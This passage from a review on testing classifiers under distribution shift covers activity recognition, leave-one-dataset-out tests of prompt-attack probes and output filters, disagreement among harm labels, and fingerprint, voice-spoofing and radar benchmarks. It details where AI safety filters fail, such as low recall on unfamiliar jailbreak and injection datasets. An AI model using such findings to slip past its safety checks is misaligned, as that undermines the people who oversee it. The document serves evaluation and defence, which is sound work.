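- For a change of time, they cut each recording in three of the datasets into four successive segments.

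Two of the six datasets count as activity data only under a loose definition, since one contains muscle signals from hand gestures and the other contains physiological signals of emotion.

Lu and colleagues compared 16 training methods. The baseline is plain training (empirical risk minimisation), which pools all the training domains and minimises the average error. Most of the others try to make the classifier less sensitive to differences between domains. CORAL, for example, penalises the classifier if the means and covariances of its internal features differ across domains. They used two types of neural network, a convolutional network and a Transformer, and trained 88,320 networks in total.

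No method was best in every test. CORAL was best for new people on one dataset, URM was best on another, and plain training was best for new sensor positions. The rankings also changed with the network. ERM++, a refined version of plain training, ranked first with the convolutional network and 14th with the Transformer, while LAG, a method designed for activity recognition, rose from 12th to the top three. Lu and colleagues caution that they modified some methods to fit a common codebase, which may have lowered LAG's results. Even so, a developer couldn't assume that the best method with one network would also be the best with another.

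HAROOD's tasks have different activities and numbers of classes, so its scores can't be compared to find which shift is hardest. *BenchHAR* (Cai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison easier by using the same eight activities throughout. It combines 14 datasets with over 300 people and tests methods that learn first from unlabelled windows and then from labelled ones. On datasets left out of training, the best of 192 combinations of method, network and sensor type reached an F1 of 61.3%. Cai and colleagues say that tests within one dataset usually score over 80%.

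They then varied one factor at a time. The table gives the average F1 of four methods that used only accelerometer data.

| What was new in the test data | F1 |
|---|---|
| The people | 70.3% |
| The type of device (consumer or research) | 50.8% to 55.9% |
| The part of the body | 38.3% to 49.6% |

New people were the easiest case by a wide margin. In that test, the training data still included other people from the same datasets, with the same devices and sensor positions. Cai and colleagues therefore warn that splitting by person alone may overestimate how robust a classifier is. Part of the difference may come from the amount of training data, since a classifier trained only on trunk-worn sensors has fewer examples as well as less varied ones.

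Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, also found that position matters a great deal. To measure how different two domains are, they trained a simple classifier to tell which of the two a window came from. If its accuracy is a, the difference between the domains is

d = max(0, 2a − 1)

which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 1 if it is always right. Changing only the position of the phone gave an average of 0.91, while changing the dataset and keeping roughly the same position gave 0.78. A high value shows that the signals differ and doesn't by itself show that an activity classifier will fail on them. In this study the accuracies pointed the same way, at about 48% for new positions and 68% for new datasets with plain training. However, the classifiers in the position test had learned from only three domains, all from a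 single dataset, and those in the dataset test had learned from five.

### Choosing a model without the test data

Developers try different settings and save checkpoints (copies of the model) during training, so they end up with many candidate models. If they pick the one that does best on the held-out domain, that domain has influenced the result and is no longer a fair test of how the model does on unseen data.

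Lu and colleagues measured the effect by choosing models in two ways. First, they set aside a fifth of the data from the training domains and chose the settings that did best on it. Then they chose the settings that did best on the test domain itself, which they call oracle selection. Oracle selection gave nearly 2 percentage points higher accuracy. They include it only to show what each method could achieve, and say it is not a valid way to run a benchmark because nobody has the test domain in advance.

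Two points is large compared with the gains from new methods. Napoli and Borin ran 410,400 experiments on smartphone data, holding out entire datasets or body positions for testing. On average over four networks, none of 12 alternative training objectives was significantly better than plain training. Combinations of objective, starting weights and changes to the network did better, and the best gained 2.9 points on new datasets and 4.9 on new positions. These gains are probably slightly too high because, although Napoli and Borin chose the settings and checkpoints without the test data, they then ranked 260 combinations by their accuracy on it.

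They also compared the checkpoint that looked best on the training domains with the one that was actually best on the test domain. For their ten best combinations of all three kinds of change, the average gains over plain training were:

| Held out | Checkpoint chosen without test data | Checkpoint chosen with test data |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 2.3 points | 4.3 points |
| Positions | 2.0 points | 7.6 points |

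Choosing a checkpoint without the test data recovered 53% of the possible gain on new datasets and 26% on new positions. Napoli and Borin call model selection a major bottleneck. But some of the missing gain may never have been achievable, because the highest of 100 fluctuating scores will be above average even if no checkpoint is really better than the others.

DomainBed includes another rule for choosing a model, which neither study used. In addition to the test domain, the developer holds out each training domain in turn and chooses the model that does best on the held-out training domains. This bases the choice on data unfamiliar to the model and leaves the test domain untouched, but it requires many more training runs.

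### What carries over to text filters

HAROOD and the smartphone study both state that they follow DomainBed's protocol, so its influence on activity recognition is documented. A second benchmark, WILDS, includes both sensor and text data. Its ten datasets include camera-trap photographs of animals and online comments labelled as toxic or not. The camera-trap test uses cameras that are absent from the training data, while the comment test checks whether accuracy holds up for comments that mention particular demographic groups, all of which also appear in training. WILDS shows that researchers have studied both problems as distribution shift, but it is not evidence that the developers of output filters took their tests from work on sensors. Applying the lessons of activity recognition to filters is therefore an analogy, and it is justified only to the extent that the problems are similar.

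Leakage can occur in much the same way when testing safety filters. If a tester randomly split a collection like Anthropic's, which includes translated and paraphrased copies, versions of the same example would end up in both the training and test sets, much like overlapping windows. So would unfinished pieces of the same answer. The tester can avoid this by splitting the original examples before making the variants. The same generator would still have written text in both sets, as when a new recording comes from a person already in the training data. A stricter test holds out a generator or a whole dataset, as leave-one-dataset-out testing does for safety classifiers.

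A new dataset usually changes the subjects, the generator and the labellers at once, so testers can't tell which change caused a drop in recall. If they instead give the same prompts to a new generator and have the same people label its answers, they can more confidently attribute a drop to the generator. Setting a filter's threshold or fitting a calibration correction on the held-out data is also oracle selection.

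The analogy between activity recognition and output filtering is weakest for the labels. Napoli and Borin assume that the set of activities is the same in every domain, and walking is the same activity whichever phone records it. For output filters, the meaning of a label can also change (concept shift), so a filter can fail on a new dataset only because that dataset's labellers defined harm differently. People also rarely try to fool a motion sensor they are wearing, so none of these benchmarks measures how well a classifier works when someone does.

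## Holding out whole datasets when testing safety classifiers

Developers of safety classifiers can hold out whole datasets the way activity researchers hold out people. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) adapted this leave-one-dataset-out test from DomainBed and WILDS and applied it to classifiers that detect attacks in prompts. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about output filters, but they show in detail what the method can reveal and where it can mislead.

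### The procedure

Fomin collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email, document or tool result that a model is processing. The benign ones include everyday questions and emails from the Enron corpus. Fomin merged one very small dataset into another that uses the same setup, which left 17 to hold out.

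The classifier is a linear probe on the activations of a language model, in the main experiment Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The test has six steps:

1. Run every prompt through the language model and record the activations of its last layer at the end of the user's message.
2. Set aside one dataset, Dᵢ.
3. Train a new probe on all the other datasets.
4. Score the prompts in Dᵢ with that probe and measure its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5.
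5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every dataset, which produces 17 probes.
6. Put the scores from all 17 together and compute one AUROC.

For comparison, Fomin ran ordinary five-fold cross-validation, in which every dataset is in both the training and the test data.

| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, datasets held out | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
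| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

(The two scores in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points.) For Llama, the chance that a random benign prompt scores above a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The official test sets that come with six of the datasets did not reveal the problem. The AUROC on them was 0.997 because their prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts.

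### Large differences between datasets

The next table gives the Llama probe's accuracy on each dataset, and on the official test set where there is one.

| Dataset | Contents | Malicious | Official test set | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | injections in emails, code and tables | 95% | – | 63.1% |
| WildJailbreak | jailbreaks | 91% | – | 78.6% |
| Jayavibhav | jailbreaks and injections | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
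| Qualifire | jailbreaks and role-play | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Deepset | attempts to override instructions | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | manipulated context | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| InjecAgent | injections in tool results | 100% | – | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | harmful requests | 100% | – | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | password extraction | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| LLMail | injections in emails | 100% | – | 71.4% |
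| Yanismiraoui | multilingual jailbreaks | 100% | – | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | harmful requests | 100% | – | 42.8% |
| Dolly | instructions | 0% | – | 99.6% |
| OpenOrca | instructions | 0% | – | 98.0% |
| SoftAge | prompt-writing tasks | 0% | – | 95.1% |
| 10k Prompts | varied prompts | 0% | – | 92.4% |
| Enron | emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |

On a wholly malicious dataset, accuracy is the same as recall, and on a wholly benign one it is 100% minus the false-positive rate. The probe's recall was thus 91% on AdvBench but 43% on HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. Its false-positive rate on Enron emails rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when no Enron emails were in the training data. (Fomin capped the size of the held-out datasets, so the two columns don't use exactly the same prompts, and Deepset's test set has only 116.)

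The results also depended on the language model. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, and the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

Because accuracy differs so much between datasets, the average is a poor guide to accuracy on the next one. The 17 accuracies average 80.6%, with a standard error of about 4 points if we treat the datasets as a random sample, which they are not. Fomin's confidence interval for the pooled AUROC, 0.911 to 0.915, is much narrower because it reflects the number of prompts and ignores the choice of datasets. *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeats the test with 29 datasets and reports a standard deviation in accuracy of 25 to 30 points between datasets, compared with about 1 point in ordinary cross-validation. The choice of held-out dataset also mattered more than the type of probe.

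### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Fomin suggests this happens because the probe partly learns which dataset a prompt came from. Of the 17 datasets, six are entirely malicious and five entirely benign. A probe that recognises the layout of an Enron email can correctly label all 10,000 Enron emails without learning anything about attacks. This shortcut works in cross-validation but doesn't help on a dataset the probe has never seen.

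To check that the datasets are recognisable, Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts the activations into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, with each number ideally corresponding to one concept. Accuracy was 89.1% with the raw activations that the main probe uses.

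Being able to name the dataset doesn't prove that the probe relies on dataset identity. The datasets also differ in ways that matter, since one contains password attacks and another poisoned emails. Single-class datasets don't fully explain the gap in accuracy between cross-validation and holding out whole datasets, which was still 12.5 points on five mixed datasets with BIPIA excluded.

Fomin then looked for individual features that depend on one dataset. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's coefficient retention is

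rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe. Its weight is 1.9 without dataset A, 1.8 without B and 0.1 without C. The ratios to the full weight are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.05. The retention is the lowest of these, 0.05, so nearly all of the feature's weight depends on C. Fomin counts a retention below 0.5 as a sign of a shortcut. By this rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama (28%) were shortcuts, compared with 44% for Gemma. The Llama figure ranges from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

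A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. Mosscap is the only source of password attacks, so a feature that correctly detects such attacks could lose its weight when Mosscap is left out. The formula can't distinguish that feature from one that detects Mosscap's formatting. When Fomin removed the 14 suspected shortcuts from the Llama probe, the average AUROC on the mixed datasets changed by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

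### Seven remedies that did not work

Fomin tried seven standard ways of making a classifier depend less on the source of its data, testing the first six on Llama and the seventh on Gemma.

| Remedy | Change in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
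| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 points |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 points |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 points |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 points |
| Set 22 suspected shortcut features to zero | +0.7 points |

These changes are measured in accuracy, so they cannot be subtracted from the 8.4-point gap in AUROC. But held-out accuracy on Llama was about 82%, so a gain of less than one point leaves nearly all the errors in place.

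The most informative attempt was removing the directions that identify a dataset. This raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail but lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect overall. Some of the identifying directions therefore seem to carry information about attacks too, so removing them also removes that information. The tuning was not exhaustive, and other settings or methods might do better. The result fits the work on motion sensors, where most alternatives to plain training also gained little.

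### Scores from separately trained probes

The pooled AUROC could exaggerate the gap because it compares every malicious prompt with every benign one, including pairs that different probes scored. Suppose one probe gives its held-out malicious prompt 0.3 and its benign prompt 0.1, and another gives its own two prompts 0.9 and 0.5. Each probe ranks its prompts perfectly, but in the pooled set the malicious prompt at 0.3 is below the benign one at 0.5. One of the four pairs is therefore in the wrong order, and the AUROC is 0.75.

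This is less of a problem in ordinary cross-validation, because its five probes are trained on nearly the same mix of data and their scores should be on nearly the same scale. Fomin had to pool at least some of the scores, since AUROC can't be calculated for a dataset with only one class. For the six datasets with both classes, the separate AUROCs ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard.

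Pooling probably doesn't explain most of the gap. *Latent Undertow* averages the AUROCs of the separate datasets rather than pooling them, and its best probe still reached only 0.918 on unfamiliar data, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. That experiment uses the same Llama model, so it isn't a fully independent confirmation.

Some of the mismatch in scores would also occur in use. A deployed filter has one set of weights, but it may still give emails higher scores than questions, in which case a single threshold can't suit both. In Fomin's test, the best threshold (by F1) was 0.01 for two of the mixed datasets and 0.73 for another. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tests detectors on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, and reports mean false-positive rates of 47% and 33% for two of them. Few operators could accept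 either rate. Tuning the threshold on each held-out dataset would hide such failures, so *Latent Undertow* keeps it fixed.

### When datasets disagree about harm

Part of the drop on a held-out dataset may be concept shift, in which the same label means different things in different datasets. Of the seven benchmarks Hu combined, one labels immoral actions, another hostile statements about groups, and a third harmful answers read together with their prompts. *CourtGuard* (2026) applies a single policy to several safety benchmarks and finds that some of the original labels have to be reversed. Those labels may follow a different policy rather than be wrong.

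Disagreement can be large even within one dataset. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), new annotators agreed with the original labels on 72.5% of the prompts they checked from WildGuardMix, a common training set for guard models. A classifier that matched the new annotators perfectly would score only 72.5% against the original labels on those prompts.

*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compares two judges on the same 400 responses. Llama Guard labeled 62 of them unsafe, and a judge based on a DeepSeek model labeled 26 of those 62 safe. The two judges' labels matched on 90% of the 400, but if Llama Guard's labels had been the ground truth, the second judge's recall would have been 58%. A tester might then have blamed unfamiliar data for the low recall, when the cause was Llama Guard's stricter standard of harm.

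*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic methods for deciding whether a jailbreak succeeded. One counts incomplete or fictional answers as successes, while another requires a sufficiently complete answer. On 400 human-labeled responses, their F1 scores ranged from 81.2% to 92.5%. Five of the six used the same underlying language model, so much of the difference must come from how each method defines and checks success. The best method was introduced with this dataset and may share its assumptions, but it also came first on a second dataset.

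Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, found a much wider range by having eight language models grade the same 900 responses under one set of instructions. The share they judged to comply with the harmful request ran from 1.0% to 24.8%. Much of this spread came from errors by three small models, which labelled most compliant answers as evasive, but the other five still ranged from 12.2% to 24.8%. Small decisions about the grading rules also changed the results. For example, some responses answered a request for help with stealing card data by explaining how to protect it. Counting such answers as evasive instead of as refusals raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 points.

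Label disagreement can't explain all of Fomin's results. Nobody would argue that 17% of the Enron emails are attacks, so those false alarms are real mistakes. It is harder to say how much label disagreement contributes on the jailbreak datasets, where it is less clear what counts as an attack.

A better test starts by labelling all the datasets under the same rules. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* with 32,460 items from nine datasets. Three language models labelled every item, and human annotators settled the 38% where the models disagreed about safety or harm category. The researchers then held out two whole datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, and fine-tuned existing filters on most of the rest.

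| Fine-tuned filter | Accuracy, familiar sources | Accuracy, held-out sources | F1, familiar sources | F1, held-out sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88.2% | 84.8% | 90.5% | 66.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 88.6% | 83.9% | 90.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 89.2% | 83.1% | 91.4% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 89.0% | 81.5% | 91.3% | 36.9% |

Accuracy fell slightly and F1 fell sharply, partly because unsafe items are much rarer in the held-out sources. The published figures imply that 15% to 24% of the held-out items are unsafe, so a filter that passed everything would have had an accuracy of at least 76%. The larger Qwen3Guard also got worse at detecting unsafe items. The same figures imply that its recall fell from at least 84% on familiar sources to at most 35% on the held-out ones. A common set of labels therefore did not remove the drop, at least for this filter.

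Another possible remedy is to give the classifier each dataset's own definition of harm. When Hu had two language models relabel 150 items using the benchmarks' policies, their labels agreed closely with the originals (κ of 0.89 and 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a paper on hate speech, warns that if the same definition always accompanies the same dataset in training, the classifier can use the definition to identify the dataset.

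### Classifiers that read responses

Nobody seems to have published a full leave-one-dataset-out test of classifiers that read responses. The experiment by Mo and colleagues comes close, since its training data include conversations with responses, but *ConsisGuard* (2026) lists both held-out datasets as prompt benchmarks. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tests guard models on responses from one held-out dataset, BeaverTails, whereas a full test would hold out each dataset in turn.

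Response datasets give a filter another shortcut, because different datasets often use different models to generate their responses. All the responses in BeaverTails came from one model, Alpaca-7B, according to *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026). A filter could learn to recognise Alpaca's style along with the harm in its answers.

Some shortcuts are common to nearly all response datasets, so holding out one dataset won't expose them. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026), a company report on a response filter, describes one such shortcut in the filter's first version. When tested on pairs of a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt, that version classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs, because it had mostly learned to judge the prompt. Its average F1 on six public response benchmarks was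 72.8%, a mediocre score that didn't reveal the fault. After further training on responses designed to break the shortcut, the average rose to 83.6%. Tests of a response filter need such matched pairs as well as held-out datasets.

### Held-out datasets that are not really new

Public safety datasets reuse material from one another and often follow similar methods, so the held-out dataset may closely resemble one used in training. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes SafeRLHF, a common test of response filters, as a "sibling project" to BeaverTails. If a filter is trained on one of these, the other is a weak test of how it handles unfamiliar inputs.

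Fomin's data show how much accuracy on a held-out dataset can depend on having a similar dataset in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench are close together in the language model's activations, and accuracy on them fell from about 70% when Fomin held out one at a time to 45% when both were held out. Exact duplicates were also common, at 10.5%, and all were benign prompts that appear in more than one benign dataset. Holding out one of those datasets leaves copies of its prompts in the training data, so the low false-positive rates on some benign sets may be underestimates. Fomin acknowledges that when datasets share methods, the test understates how much performance drops in deployment. If the public datasets are unlike an operator's real traffic, the test could understate or overstate the drop.

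A finished commercial filter is harder to test this way, because an outsider can't retrain it without a given dataset. Fomin compared his probe with Llama Guard 3 at a false-positive rate of 3% on benign prompts. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, and the probe caught 63.9%. But Llama Guard may have trained on the datasets used to test it, while the probe had not. Part of Llama Guard's lead could come from contamination, meaning that its training data included test items or close copies of them, and part could come from better training.

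New test items avoid this uncertainty if they are otherwise like the old ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that the accuracy of the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 unpublished ones. The unpublished prompts were also of different kinds, so contamination may explain only part of the fall.

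A held-out dataset may still affect a probe indirectly, because the probe uses the activations of a language model that may have been trained on that dataset. Enron's emails and AdvBench were public well before Meta released Llama-3.1 in 2024, so the model's training data could have included them. LLMail dates from 2025, so its test items can't have been in Llama-3.1's training data.

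## How fingerprint, voice and radar recognition are tested on kinds they were not trained on

A held-out dataset may contain the same kinds of attack as the training data even though it comes from a new source, as with AdvBench and HarmBench. The builders of fingerprint readers, voice-recognition systems and military radar also need to know how their classifiers handle new kinds of input, because nobody can list in advance every material for a fake finger, every speech synthesiser or every vehicle the radar might detect. Each field has a shared public test for this.

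### Fake fingers in new materials and on new sensors

A fingerprint reader can accept a replica as a live finger, so manufacturers add a liveness detector, a classifier that decides whether the image shows a real finger. The University of Cagliari and Clarkson University have tested these detectors about every two years since 2009 in the LivDet competition. In most editions, the organisers gave entrants genuine and fake fingerprints for training, then ran the entrants' software on withheld images. In recent editions, the threshold between fake and live has been 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Entrants know this in advance, so nobody can tune the threshold on the test data.

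The first three editions of the LivDet competition used much the same materials to make fake fingerprints. Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series*, suspect that this let entrants tune their detectors to those materials. In 2015 the organisers also tested detectors on some materials that were absent from training, and in the next three editions every test material was new.

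Good detectors sometimes handled new materials well. The three best entries missed an average of 5.0% of fakes in 2017 and 4.8% in 2019, but 27.0% in 2021. Casula, Micheletto and colleagues (2021) report in *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition* that a new way of making the fakes particularly affected the results. However, the best entries also missed 17.1% of the fakes made in the traditional way. A likely reason, according to the 2022 review, is that the 2021 training set contained silicone and latex but nothing resembling glue. The two hardest test materials were glue-like. Detectors had missed one of them much less often in the 2019 test, when the training set included wood glue. Detectors seem to do better on a new material if they trained on something similar.

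*LivDet2023* (Micheletto, Casula and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to new sensors. Entrants received genuine and fake prints from two named sensors, but only genuine prints from two others, whose names the organisers withheld. For all four sensors, the test fakes were made from new materials. On average, entries missed 14.9% of fakes on the known sensors and 39.6% on the unknown ones. The accuracy of complete systems, which also check whose finger it is, fell only from about 88% to 84%. Three-fifths of the comparisons used to calculate accuracy involved genuine fingers, which partly hid the increase in missed fakes.

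The published results also let readers compare individual sensors. The table covers only fakes made by the newer method, because the organisers used no others on the unknown sensors.

| Sensor | Fakes from it in training | Average missed, 17 entries | Best and worst entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermalog | Yes | 9.4% | 0.6% and 31.3% |
| GreenBit | Yes | 21.3% | 0.03% and 65.9% |
| Jenetric | No | 25.4% | 0% and 59.9% |
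| Integrated Biometrics | No | 53.7% | 0.9% and 100% |

Jenetric was only slightly harder than GreenBit, so most of the gap between known and unknown sensors comes from one device. With two sensors in each group, the averages are weak evidence about what would happen on a fifth sensor.

The latest edition, which Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2026) describe in *LivDet2025*, can't provide error rates for known and unknown materials. The organisers supplied no training data, and entrants chose their own datasets and declared them. The results still differ greatly by the way the fakes were made. These are for the GreenBit sensor:

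| Entry | Genuine fingers rejected | Traditional fakes missed | Newer fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | 2.2% | 15.4% | 28.1% |
| Dermalog | 0.9% | 3.3% | 57.5% |
| JIIOV | 1.8% | 6.6% | 48.8% |

(Dermalog's entry did far worse in another challenge of the same competition, missing 96% of all fakes.) UNIFESP missed the fewest of the newer fakes, although it trained only on LivDet data from 2017 and earlier, before the newer method appeared in the competition. Dermalog and JIIOV both declared using the 2021 data, which include such fakes, but they may have used only part of the data. So even when entrants list their datasets, we can't be sure which kinds of fake were new to a detector.

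A new device can also cause false alarms. Only one entry classified phone photographs of fingers. It rejected at most 1.4% of genuine fingers on three phone models, which Orrù and colleagues say were also in its training data. On a Huawei phone that was not in its training data, it caught almost all the fakes but rejected 93% of genuine fingers, so a test with only fakes would have made the Huawei phone look like the easiest device.

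### Reporting the worst kind

The international standard for these tests is ISO/IEC 30107-3, and its current edition is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). It has one error rate for attacks and another for genuine users:

- APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) = the share of attacks of one kind that the detector accepts as genuine
- BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) = the share of genuine presentations that the detector rejects as attacks

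Testers calculate APCER separately for each kind of fake, such as each material. To summarise kinds that take similar skill and resources to use, they report the highest APCER instead of the average. For an output filter, APCER would be 100% minus the recall on one kind of harm, and BPCER would be the false-positive rate.

Suppose a tester has 100 fakes of each of ten kinds, and the detector misses 40 fakes of one kind and 10 of the other 900.

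| | Fakes | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest kind | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Other nine kinds | 900 | 10 | 1.1% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The detector misses 5% of fakes on average, but an attacker who discovers the hardest kind to detect will succeed 40% of the time. The average also depends on how many fakes of each kind the tester made. For the same detector, it would be 1.1% without the hardest kind and 8.2% with twice as many fakes of that kind.

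In the 2015 LivDet competition, a complete fingerprint system missed 6.3% of fakes overall but 28% of those made of Play-Doh. Two years later, the best system missed 1.6% overall and 10% of the Play-Doh ones. The worst kind can be a known one. Play-Doh was one of three known materials in the 2015 systems test, according to *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (2016), so a tester who looked only at the unknown materials would have overlooked this weakness.

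LivDet adopted the standard's terms in 2021, but the APCER in its overall results combines all materials. Readers therefore have to check whether an APCER figure is for one kind or an average.

The miss rate for the worst kind is reliable only if the tester tries enough items of each kind. Suppose a detector misses 5% of fakes of each of ten kinds in the long run, and the tester tries 20 of each. There is a 54% chance that at least one kind will show a miss rate of 15% or more by luck. The tester should therefore publish the number of items beside each rate and retest the apparent worst kind on fresh items. Measuring rare failures requires far larger samples, which is also a difficulty in testing automated cars.

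The 2023 edition of the standard also added a measure called RIAPAR, which the biometrics company ID R&D describes as essentially the sum of false accepts and false rejects for a complete system. In *LivDet2025*, UNIFESP's complete system accepted 0.2% of fakes, which would have put it first if attack rate were the only measure, but it failed to recognise 99.7% of genuine users, so the sum is 99.9%.

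### Voices from synthesis methods absent from training

ASVspoof is a series of challenges for detectors of fake speech, which someone might use to impersonate a caller or fabricate a public figure's statement. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth edition, which used different speakers and synthesis methods for training, development (tuning the detector) and evaluation.

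| Part | Speakers | Genuine recordings | Fake recordings | Synthesis methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 18,797 | 163,560 | 8 |
| Development | 785 | 31,334 | 109,616 | 8 |
| Evaluation | 737 | 138,688 | 542,086 | 16 |

Seven of the 16 new methods in the evaluation data modify or extend a method from the development data, and an eighth uses a different version of YourTTS, a program also used for the development data. The test therefore includes both small and large departures from what entrants had seen, but the overall score combines them.

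The usual measure is the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it rejects. Two detectors that had done well on earlier editions had EERs of 29.1% and 36.0%. The best entry that used only the official data reached 8.6%. In an open category, where entrants could add other data and large pre-trained speech models, the best entry reached 2.6%. The organisers prohibited training data that overlapped with the evaluation data, but a large pre-trained model has been trained on a much wider range of speech, so the evaluation inputs are less unfamiliar to it.

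Detectors that did well on the development data didn't always do well on the evaluation data. *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025) lists nine versions of a detector. The version with the lowest EER on the development data, 0.34%, had an EER of 4.75% on the evaluation data. The version with the lowest evaluation EER, 4.17%, had a development EER of 1.82%. Choosing by development results would have missed the best version on the evaluation data, as often happened with motion sensors. New synthesis methods explain only part of the increase in EER from development to evaluation data, because the organisers also compressed many evaluation recordings.

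EER, like AUROC, hides badly placed thresholds. The main ranking of ASVspoof 5 used the detection cost

DCF(τ) = 1.90 × P(genuine rejected) + P(fake accepted)

where τ is the threshold. The factor 1.90 comes from assuming that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a genuine recording. Wang and colleagues calculated this cost at the best possible threshold for each entry, and again at a threshold fixed in advance by the same assumptions. For the best open entry, the cost was 0.075 at its best threshold and 1.0 at the fixed one, which is what a detector that accepts everything would get. Its scores all lay above the fixed threshold. Entrants didn't have to calibrate their scores, and a simple conversion might have fixed the problem, but the ranking gave no hint of it.

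A separate track tested systems that verify a caller's identity as well as detecting fakes. *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge* (2024) gives results for an entry that came first in both categories but was also weaker against some synthesis methods than others. It uses another weighted cost, on which accepting every caller scores 1. With only the official data, the entry's overall cost was 0.28, but the costs for individual methods ranged from 0.08 to 0.63. With outside data, the overall cost fell to 0.076 and the highest to 0.197. The version of YourTTS was the hardest method in both cases, even though the development data included a related method.

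The same method, the YourTTS version, was still causing errors two years later. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company's paper on its own product, reports detecting at least 99.9% of the fakes from 15 of the 16 methods, but the YourTTS version accounts for 146 of the 302 errors. Descriptions of all 16 methods had been public since 2024, so these results are weaker evidence about methods that don't exist yet. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) reports different weaknesses in its model, which was most confused by an older synthesiser and six adversarial methods.

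Outside contributors made the evaluation fakes and tuned them against stand-in detectors that the organisers had trained. This adversarial tuning is useful because it makes the test harder than a random sample of synthetic speech would. However, the contributors had no access to the entrants' detectors, so the test doesn't cover adaptive attacks.

Orrù and colleagues also used a stand-in detector to alter images of fake fingers. JIIOV's detector then missed 78% of fakes made from one material, up from 31%. Dermalog's miss rates fell to nearly zero, partly because its software could no longer process many of the images. Results should report these processing failures separately.

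### Radar images under listed conditions

In the 1990s, the US research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory ran a programme called MSTAR to develop software that recognises military vehicles in radar images. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) lists the ten vehicle types in the public data, which include two tanks, four armoured vehicles, a truck and a bulldozer. The images show each vehicle from all sides at a resolution of about 30 centimetres. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) calls the data a key benchmark for the past three decades.

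Researchers divide MSTAR tests into standard operating conditions, where the test images closely resemble the training images, and extended operating conditions, which introduce a larger, stated change. The numbers for viewing angle below are from *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025). The angle is the depression angle, measured downwards from the horizontal to the radar's line of sight.

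| Condition | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ten types at 17° | The same types at 15° |
| Extended, angle | 17° | Three types at 15°, 30° and 45° |
| Extended, angle | 17° | Four types at 30° |
| Extended, variant | Some versions of a vehicle | Other versions of it |
| Extended, articulation | Movable parts in one position | Parts in another position, such as a turned turret |

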